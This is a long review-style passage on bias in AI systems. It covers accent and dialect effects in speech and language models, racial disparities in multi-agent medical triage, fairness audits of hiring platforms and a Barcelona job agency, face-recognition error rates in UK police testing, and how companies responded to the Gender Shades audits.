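*Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) provides stronger evidence by pairing identical recordings of native speakers with different faces. In English, most of the closed models (those available only through their makers' services) reported a non-native accent when the face was Asian. Because the audio was identical, the models must have learned to link Asian faces with foreign speech. In Korean, however, the same models rated speakers as more competent when any face was shown, with the largest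 gains for White and Black faces. The default speaker seems to depend on the language, and departing from that default does not always lower a score.

Automatic measures of speech can also have a built-in norm. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) describes applying UTMOS, software that predicts how natural a voice sounds, to recordings of Japanese people speaking English. Less proficient speakers tended to get lower scores, even though every speaker was a real person. A developer who uses such scores to choose between synthetic voices may unintentionally favour native accents.

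Such a norm could have medical consequences. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), a UK pilot study, found no significant difference in transcription accuracy between monolingual and multilingual participants. Yet the screening models wrongly flagged healthy multilingual people more often. Models that used features of the participants' language were more accurate overall but also more biased. The models may have mistaken ordinary differences between monolingual and multilingual speech for signs of decline.

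### Why speech studies disagree

Other experiments have found smaller effects of accent, or effects that appear in some tasks but not others. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used human recordings instead of cloned voices. In its main accent test, 406 people with six different first languages read the same English paragraph. Twelve models then had to suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a story, cast the speaker in a film, profile them as a luxury shopper or review them as a job candidate.

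Lin and colleagues scored how much the content of the responses differed between groups, from 0 for identical distributions to 100 for no overlap. Suppose a model suggests cooking to 60% of women and 40% of men, and hiking to everyone else. The distributions differ by 20 percentage points, so the score is 20. The highest score in the study was 46, for the hobbies that the model DeSTA2.5-Audio suggested to women and men. With two groups, a score of 46 means the distributions overlap by 54%, although Lin and colleagues write that such distributions barely overlap.

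For accent, the average score was 12.3 for hobbies and 2.3 for job candidates. Six of the twelve models showed statistically significant accent differences in hobbies, but only DeSTA2.5-Audio did in candidate reviews, where four models scored zero. The low candidate scores may not mean that the models treat accents equally, because the speakers had read a standard paragraph instead of answering an interview question, and a model that gives everybody the same verdict on an irrelevant answer will score zero. In a smaller collection, with 24 speakers reading 400 sentences each, seven models showed statistically significant differences in candidate reviews, though the average score was only 2.0.

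A high score can also be noise. Gemma-3n-E2B's score of 16.4 for hobbies was not statistically significant, whereas Step-Audio-2-mini's 5.6 was. The scores also don't show whether any group is treated worse. Suggesting different hobbies to Korean and French speakers is stereotyping, but neither group necessarily gets worse advice. Because the test compared only non-native speakers with one another, it cannot reveal a preference for native accents, and a model that treated all non-native speakers equally badly would get a perfect score.

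In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked nine models multiple-choice questions in synthetic speech and found that accent had little effect. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 81.0% for American voices, 81.1% for British voices and 80.3% for Indian voices. One percentage point is only four of the 400 questions. Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 6.75 points.

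The studies' different response formats may help explain their differing results. A multiple-choice question has one correct letter, so a model can score full marks even if it gives one speaker a less detailed explanation. Open-ended advice can differ in length and detail.

| Study | Voices | Task | Effect of accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | Cloned, two per accent | Advice, rated by an AI judge | Not significant overall |
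| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | Cloned, two per accent | Advice, ranked by people | Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below US English |
| Lin and colleagues | 406 human speakers, all non-native | Suggesting hobbies | Significant in 6 of 12 models |
| Lin and colleagues | 406 human speakers, all non-native | Reviewing job candidates | Significant in 1 of 12 models |
| Wei and colleagues | Synthetic | Multiple choice | About one percentage point in English for Gemini 2.5 Flash |

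The effect of accent also depends on the model. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) tested two models on spoken questions that invite stereotypes, using American and British accents. On questions about race combined with social class where the context supplied the answer, LLaMA-Omni was right 39% of the time in the American accent and 63% in the British one, while Qwen2-Audio was right 95% and 94% of the time. In the other six categories, LLaMA-Omni's accuracy on questions with the answer in the context differed by less than two percentage points between accents, so a single large gap may not represent a model's general behaviour.

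Many of the models in these experiments are out of date. Besides those already named, Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral-Mini-3B, Gemma-3n-E4B, the base version of Step-Audio-2-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Wei and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemini, Gemma 3n, Voxtral and Phi-4 families. By August 2026, researchers were using newer models that have superseded the Qwen and Gemini versions in the accent studies, including Qwen3.5-Omni Plus, the strongest model in *LongAudioSpan* (2026), and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which appears in *Beyond Naturalness* (2026). Qwen3-Omni produced only four of the 879 answers that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues' judge rated 1 or 2, so better models may leave less room for an accent gap, but this result doesn't establish the size of today's gap.

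### Dialect in written text

Spelling, grammar and vocabulary can reveal a writer's dialect. Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that dialect alone changed how language models judged a writer. They gave models, including the now superseded GPT-4, texts in African American English and Standard American English, and compared the words the models associated with each writer. Even without any mention of race, the models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs.

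The comparison for a word *x*, such as "lazy", is

log [*p*(*x* | dialect text) / *p*(*x* | standard text)]

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the word. A positive result means that the dialect makes the word more likely. Suppose a model gives "irresponsible" a probability of 0.4% after a dialect sentence and 0.2% after the standard version. The dialect has doubled the probability, but somebody reading the model's output would see the word only once in 250 responses instead of once in 500, and would probably never notice.

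Such a small shift can still change a decision. If a screening tool picks the more probable of "accept" and "reject", it will turn down an applicant whose probability of "accept" falls from 51% to 49%. Applicants far from the borderline would see no difference.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji used the same idea to study housing. *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026) reports that they gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had the models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate to see whether a closer relationship changed the bias. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

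Abdullah argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the sentences have the same meaning. Any difference must come from the wording, but translation can change a sentence's formality as well as its dialect, and people write informally in every dialect. Including Nigerian Standard English helps, because slang alone cannot explain lower scores for it.

The problem also occurs in German. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) describes a study in which models including GPT-5 and Llama systematically rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. GPT-5 has since been superseded too, but it is newer than the models Hofmann and colleagues tested, so the bias did not end with those models. Speakers of German dialects are not necessarily an ethnic minority, which suggests that models have learned a preference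 for standard language as well as prejudices about particular groups.

### Writing help and answer quality

A writing assistant can impose a norm on its users even if it doesn't evaluate them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more time than the Indians and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. Correcting unsuitable suggestions takes time, so an Indian writer may have to choose between writing quickly and sounding like themselves. Some writers may want a more American style, for instance when applying for a job abroad, but a default pushes writers towards that style whether or not they want it.

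Adopting the standard style does not guarantee fairer reviews. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* describes an analysis of nearly 80,000 peer reviews at a computer science conference. Reviewers were biased against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken, and this bias changed little after ChatGPT became available. Interviews with 14 participants suggested this may be because reviewers treat phrases typical of language models as a clue to an author's language background. This bias comes from the reviewers rather than the model, but it limits how much a writing assistant can help.

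Users less fluent in English may also get worse answers. In 2024, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B factual questions along with a short description of the person asking. The models tended to perform worse when the description presented the user as less proficient in English, less educated or from outside the United States. Newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers also told the models about the user outright, whereas a real user's fluency would show only in their writing.

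Language can matter far more than accent. In Wei and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 81% of questions correctly in English, 65% in Chinese and 63% in Korean. These gaps of 16 to 18 points are much larger than any the study found between English accents. Part of the difference may come from the synthetic speech, since automatic transcripts matched the script exactly for 91% of the English clips but only 68–69% of the others.

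The language a model handles best varies, however. *LongAudioSpan* found that most audio models answered multiple-choice questions better in English than in Chinese, while the Qwen-Omni family, which was developed in China, tended to do better in Chinese. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus did about equally well in both languages on multiple-choice questions and slightly better in Chinese on open-ended ones. Different developers seem to build in different defaults, so a model that favours Chinese speakers may be no more universal than one that favours English speakers.

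### A patient with no stated race

Models must also make assumptions when a request leaves out who somebody is. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that six models included hardly any female characters in stories about animals. In a medical case, the same kind of assumption could affect how a patient is treated.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied teams of models that discuss a case before deciding on it. They took 120 real emergency cases and wrote five versions of each, identical except that the patient was White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of no stated race. Five copies of one model assessed each version, exchanged their decisions over two rounds and passed them to a final step that determined the team's answer. The main outcome was triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

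The models were Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer versions have since replaced at least the Qwen and Llama models. Wang and colleagues tested each model with four ways of connecting the team members, for 20 combinations in total.

In all 20 combinations, Black patients received more urgent triage on average than otherwise identical White patients. The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. For example, one Qwen3 team assessed 360 pairs, counting three runs of each case. It rated the Black patient as more urgent in 23 pairs, the White patient as more urgent in six, and both the same in the other 331, for an average gap of (23 − 6)/360, or 0.047 levels. Hispanic and Asian patients also received more urgent triage than White patients in nearly every combination. The 20 results are not independent because they all come from the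 same 120 cases.

The version with no stated race could have shown whether the models' default patient is White, but Wang and colleagues do not report how its triage compared with each group's. In one case printed in full, the models reading the unlabelled, White and Hispanic versions all began at level 4, while those reading the Black and Asian versions began at level 3. In the paper's accuracy figures, teams using Qwen3, MedGemma and Phi-4 rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had slightly more often when the patients were unlabelled than when they were Black or White, taken as a combined group. That fits a White default, but the differences are one or two percentage points on only 60 cases, too small to confirm it.

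The teams rated Black patients as more urgent, which complicates the universal-user charge because that charge predicts worse treatment for people outside the norm. The teams tended to underestimate urgency for everyone, so the higher ratings for Black patients were slightly closer to the hospital's own decisions in four of the five models. Wang and colleagues still count the gap as a harm, because emergency departments have limited capacity and care should depend on need. They do not establish its cause. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, which discusses hiring experiments, raises the possibility that later training meant to correct bias can overcorrect.

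Discussion did not remove the difference, because each model received only one version of a patient. In the case of a 47-year-old man with a fever after a medical procedure, three of the five Qwen3 copies rated the Black version level 2 and two rated it level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2. All five kept the White version at level 3. Each team's decision was unanimous and defensible, so the gap is visible only when the two decisions are compared.

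Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed it either. In a further test with written reasons, the Black and White versions received different triage levels in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 reasons the models gave in those cases mentioned race.

Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing the race label from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the earlier decisions already contained the gap. Warning every model about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving every model the version without a race label eliminated the gap by design, with almost no change in accuracy. This works only if the label is the only clue to a patient's race, and real medical records may contain others.

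## What have fairness audits of deployed systems found?

A fairness audit systematically tests whether a system's errors or decisions differ between groups. Auditors can run one on a system that an organisation already uses, whereas the experiments on language models show only how a model could affect people. Several recent audits concern hiring and face recognition.

### How an audit works

Without the owner's help, an auditor can only submit test cases to the system and compare the responses, as economists do when they send employers fictional job applications under different names. With the owner's records, the auditor can see how real people fared. An auditor who can also run the model can work out what it would have decided about people it never assessed.

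The auditor then chooses which of the groups identified in the records to compare. The metric depends on whether the auditor knows the correct answer. In face recognition, the auditor knows whether two photographs show the same person and can count errors. A hiring auditor rarely knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so they usually compare selection rates instead.

For a group *g*, the selection rate and the impact ratio are

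*s*_g = selected applicants from *g* / all applicants from *g*

*r*_g = *s*_g / *s*_max

where *s*_max is the selection rate of the most selected group. US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Falling below this line, known as the four-fifths rule, can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

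Suppose 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants pass a screening test. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor calculates

*z* = (*s*_max − *s*_g) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*_max + 1/*n*_g))

where *p* is the share of the two groups together who passed and each *n* is a group's number of applicants. Here *p* is 0.4 and *z* is 2.9, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If only ten people from each group had applied, and five and three had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6 but *z* would be 0.9, and chance could easily explain the difference.

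### How pooling hides a disparity

Now suppose the same company screens applicants for a second job, and this time Black applicants do better.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job two | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.9 |

An auditor who pools the two jobs gets a ratio of 0.9 and finds no adverse impact. But the higher pass rate for job two doesn't help the Black applicants who failed the screening for job one, because different people applied for job two.

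### One vendor and 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of masking on a large scale in records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other employers. The records covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

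Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended, and employers were unlikely to consider those any further.

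The games that pymetrics used did not overtly reveal anyone's race, and the company aimed to remove bias from every model it built. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. The company's own researchers had also compared selection rates across all applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, with selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

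The results changed when they examined each position separately.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

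Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact on them. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of those applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

These counts are corrected for chance, since testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant differences even if every model is fair. Before correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are many tests. On average, it limits false alarms to no more than 5% of the flagged positions, or about four of the 82.

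The study does not establish why models built to avoid adverse impact produced it. One possible reason is that pymetrics balanced each model on one set of people, but employers used it on another. Applicants to a bank's graduate scheme, for example, may differ from the people in pymetrics' database in ways that affect how each demographic group plays the games.

After correction, adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions. Even pooling positions by occupation hid most of this adverse impact, since only architecture and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8.

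Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. But Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because comparing a group with the best of eight groups instead of the best of four tends to lower its ratio.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and employers could decide whether pymetrics could ask for it. As a result, fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data on Black applicants to analyse. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their totals to understate the problem. That is probably true of the number of affected applications, but the 10.6% could be too high or too low if the positions without data differ from the rest. The race categories were American, although the most common city among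 applicants was London.

The researchers write in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a Stanford HAI article for a general audience, that these tools "increase racial bias". Their study does not show an increase, because it does not compare hiring with the tools to how the same employers would have hired without them. The data also end in 2022, and results from games may not apply to software that reads CVs.

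### Rejected by every employer

An applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another. But if both employers use the same vendor, the second is more likely to reject them too, and some people may be rejected everywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection.

Among people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the expected share would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. Among people who applied for exactly ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed rate for every number of applications. But only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people. Of all applicants, 84% applied just once.

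One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a single bad session could count against an applicant for most of a year. Some employers also shared a model, which guaranteed an applicant the same score at each, though few people applied to two such employers.

People may also have kept applying because earlier applications failed, which would raise the rejection rate among frequent applicants. A simulation avoids this problem. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, producing results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person got 52 recommendations. The researchers then simulated applications by drawing models at random from those each person might plausibly have encountered. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared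 with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection was about as common as expected if each decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may result from centralised screening. The comparison is weak because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate human recruiters might also keep rejecting the same people, and the researchers had no measure of ability to rule this out. Their study also does not report systemic rejection by race, so it does not show whether minorities experience more of it.

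### A public job agency in Barcelona

Screening software is often only one step in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency. When an employer submits a vacancy, a staff member turns it into search terms, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue and shortlists candidates from the results. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an audit firm, so has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation that organisations monitor fairness continuously.

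Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less even.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
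| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The vacancies that the agency matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and a gap appeared within 15 of 20 sectors. The data do not include qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified women and men.

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio of 0.77. The ratios for the three younger groups are 0.94, 0.87 and 0.93, so only the oldest group stands out, although Galdón-Clavell writes that the gap widens with age. The data included no candidates over 55, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them or filtered them out, or somebody may have removed them from the data before the audit.

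The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at a rate of 3.5%, less than a third of the men's rate of 11.9%. The 3.5% comes from only 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist, and one person can have several records. None of the 285 records reached an employer, but this could be due to chance. The agency forwarded only 0.5% of Spanish candidates' records, and at that rate 285 independent records would produce no referrals 23% of the time.

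Some of the audit's totals are inconsistent. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack gender information but also counts more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which would leave less than 4% of the 497,000. Galdón-Clavell also reports a referral rate of 0.077% for a sample of 242 candidates from outside the EU, but even one referral in 242 would be 0.4%. The counts may refer to different units, but these discrepancies are a reason to treat the smaller groups' results with caution.

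The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points, so women's relative position improved, though the audit does not establish why.

It also cannot separate the software's effect from the staff's. TalentClue's owner did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks candidates. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used, or which candidates the searches left out.

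### Face recognition since Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known early audit of face software, tested commercial gender classifiers across intersectional groups and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. The study covered gender classification, not face recognition, but according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, it prompted NIST to examine demographic differences in face recognition. In 2019 NIST published tests of nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs, and most of the algorithms showed differences between groups.

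Face recognition software compares two photographs and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match, which is a false positive if the photographs show different people. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more missed matches, or false negatives.

The owner of a face recognition system usually sets one match threshold for everybody, because the person in a photograph is not known in advance. If an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, the same threshold will produce more false positives in the first group. In NIST's tests of men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm at a single threshold falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Polish men and one in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men, a fifteenfold difference (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*).

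False positives and false negatives tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive rates can differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent, for instance because the training data contained too few people from one group. False negatives depend more on the photography. A camera that underexposes dark skin or is badly angled for a very tall person causes more of them with any algorithm.

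When police search for a face in a database, the chance of a false match also depends on how many similar people the database contains. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) includes examples in which false positive rates were about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. But the test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to make a false match, and fewer than half as many West African women. If false matches come only from a person's own group, a rough adjustment for group size changes the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. In another of NIST's examples, the rate was no more than three times that of Eastern European women, so some algorithms come much closer to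 equal rates than others.

### The UK police database

In December 2025 the UK government published tests of the software that police use to search custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, police run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million images. The software, made by Cognitec, dates from 2020, and newer versions exist.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It added photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to a database of about 180,000 custody images, split equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match in the second set of searches is a false positive.

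| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on whether the rates are compared as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is 99 times that for White women. At 0.70, it is only about five times as high, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio of 99 is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for White women represents roughly one false positive. The difference itself is clear, since Black women also had a much higher false positive rate than Black men (9.9% against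 0.4%), a statistically significant gap.

At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappeared, but the software became more likely to miss some groups than others. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. A miss can spare a suspect an investigation, but it can also leave a missing or dead person unidentified, because police use these searches for that purpose too.

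The Home Office says that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold police use, but does not say what that threshold is. In the laboratory's results, a hit rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police tried a higher threshold but reversed the change after the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%.

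The risk of a false positive falls on people whose photographs are already in the database, because police may treat one of them as a suspect. Which people are falsely matched depends partly on whom police search for, so the laboratory recalculated its results as if the demographic mix of people in the search photographs matched arrest figures. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men account for 69% of the arrests and made up 29% of those matches. The real proportions will differ because the test database contained equal numbers from each group, unlike the police database.

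A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match before it can lead to an arrest. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. However, nobody seems to know how many people police questioned after a false match.

### How close the best systems come

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for its new search service. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm made no errors for any group on the same photographs when the threshold was between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. It found everyone who was in the database and matched no one who was not.

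Differences reappeared outside that range, but they were smaller than with the Cognitec software. At a looser threshold, where 5% of searches produced a false positive, the only significant differences were between age groups. At a much stricter threshold, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. It missed Black women more often than Black men, the reverse of the Cognitec result.

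Other evidence suggests that good systems can nearly eliminate the gap. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that an earlier test of the system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police found settings with no significant differences between groups. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) describes its latest algorithm as "top tier" for fairness on false positives in NIST's search test, though this is the company's own account.

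A perfect score on 3,914 searches does not rule out rare errors. Even if the searches were all independent, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.08%, or up to about 20 false matches in a month of 25,000 searches. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so the algorithm has many more chances to find a lookalike.

The test photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, whereas police often search with stills from CCTV, doorbells and dashboard cameras. Poor lighting can increase missed matches for people with dark skin, and Grother shows that very low resolution can make an algorithm score two different people as similar. A threshold that was fair in the laboratory may therefore not be fair on blurred images. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the service will choose its settings partly from the test results and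 monitor fairness in use.

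## Why do these harms persist after they have been found?

The latest police face recognition tests suggest that developers can close a large gap between groups, but other gaps have lasted for years after researchers reported them. Some last because a system's errors change who uses it, and others because the people who could close them gain little by doing so or have no duty to.

### When badly served users leave

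A company that retrains a model on its users' data learns most about the people who stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what can follow. In their model, the expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is

λ_k(next) = λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

where λ_k is the group's current number of users, R_k is its average loss, ν(R_k) is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b_k is the number of new users. A higher loss drives more people away, and the developer trains the next model on whoever remains.

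In the earlier example with a single adjustable number θ, a 10% minority had a loss of 0.81. Suppose half of that minority leaves, the majority stays and nobody new joins. Of every 100 users, 95 remain, and the five from the minority now make up 5.3%. Retraining moves θ from 0.1 to 0.053, which raises the minority's loss to (1 − 0.053)², or about 0.90. But the average loss among the remaining users falls from 0.09 to 0.05, so a developer who watches only the average will think the model has improved.

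The same thing can happen to a group that starts out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with two groups of the same size, where the best value of the model's parameter θ is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, so a model at θ = 0 has the same loss for both. If the share of users who stay each round is e^(−loss) and equal numbers join each group, any small imbalance grows by about 10% per round, until the model fits one group almost perfectly and the other badly. If retention depended less on the loss, the balance could hold.

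This evidence comes from models and simulations, not a live product. For their most realistic test, Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten autocomplete systems on tweets with different proportions of African American English. They had 1,000 crowd workers copy tweets in that dialect or in Standard American English, then asked them whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate the later rounds, because running the whole experiment online would have cost too much. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying, and their stated intentions may not match what they would do with a real product.

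Hashimoto and colleagues also say that feedback loops have been observed in credit markets and predictive policing, but they cite the same paper on credit for both. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) is also a model, and extends the mathematics to cases such as lending, where rejection rather than error drives people away. The shortage of Clue records from people with highly variable cycles is closer to real evidence, but the records do not show whether poor predictions drove users away.

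The loss of users also does not explain every lasting harm. Airline passengers and people in a police database cannot leave, and a developer who buys training data elsewhere does not depend on users to supply it.

### What companies fixed after Gender Shades

The best evidence on how companies respond to an audit comes from a follow-up to the *Gender Shades* study of gender classifiers. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) used the same photographs to retest the three companies named in the original study and to test two others. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

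| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Errors on darker-skinned women fell the most, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and errors on lighter-skinned men did not rise, so the companies did not have to reduce accuracy for one group to improve it for the other.

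This repair was likely because the companies sold competing products, the auditors warned them before publishing, the published results compared them by name, and the fault was easy to measure. IBM and Microsoft both emphasised the importance of training data in their public statements, but neither disclosed exactly what it had changed.

The comparison does not prove that being named caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. Amazon disputed its result and said its own tests of an updated version found "no difference" in accuracy across ethnicities, according to VentureBeat. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank, objected that the study tested facial analysis, not facial recognition. The objection is correct, so we can also learn little about facial recognition from the companies' repairs.

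A follow-up study, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), found that the repairs were narrow. It tested three companies' systems in October 2019 on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities.

| Company | Gap in gender classification | Gap in age estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

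By then auditors had publicly tested Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classification, but not Clarifai's. Fourteen months earlier, Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points on different photographs. The small gaps on these new faces also suggest that Microsoft and Amazon had not simply tuned their software to the original test.

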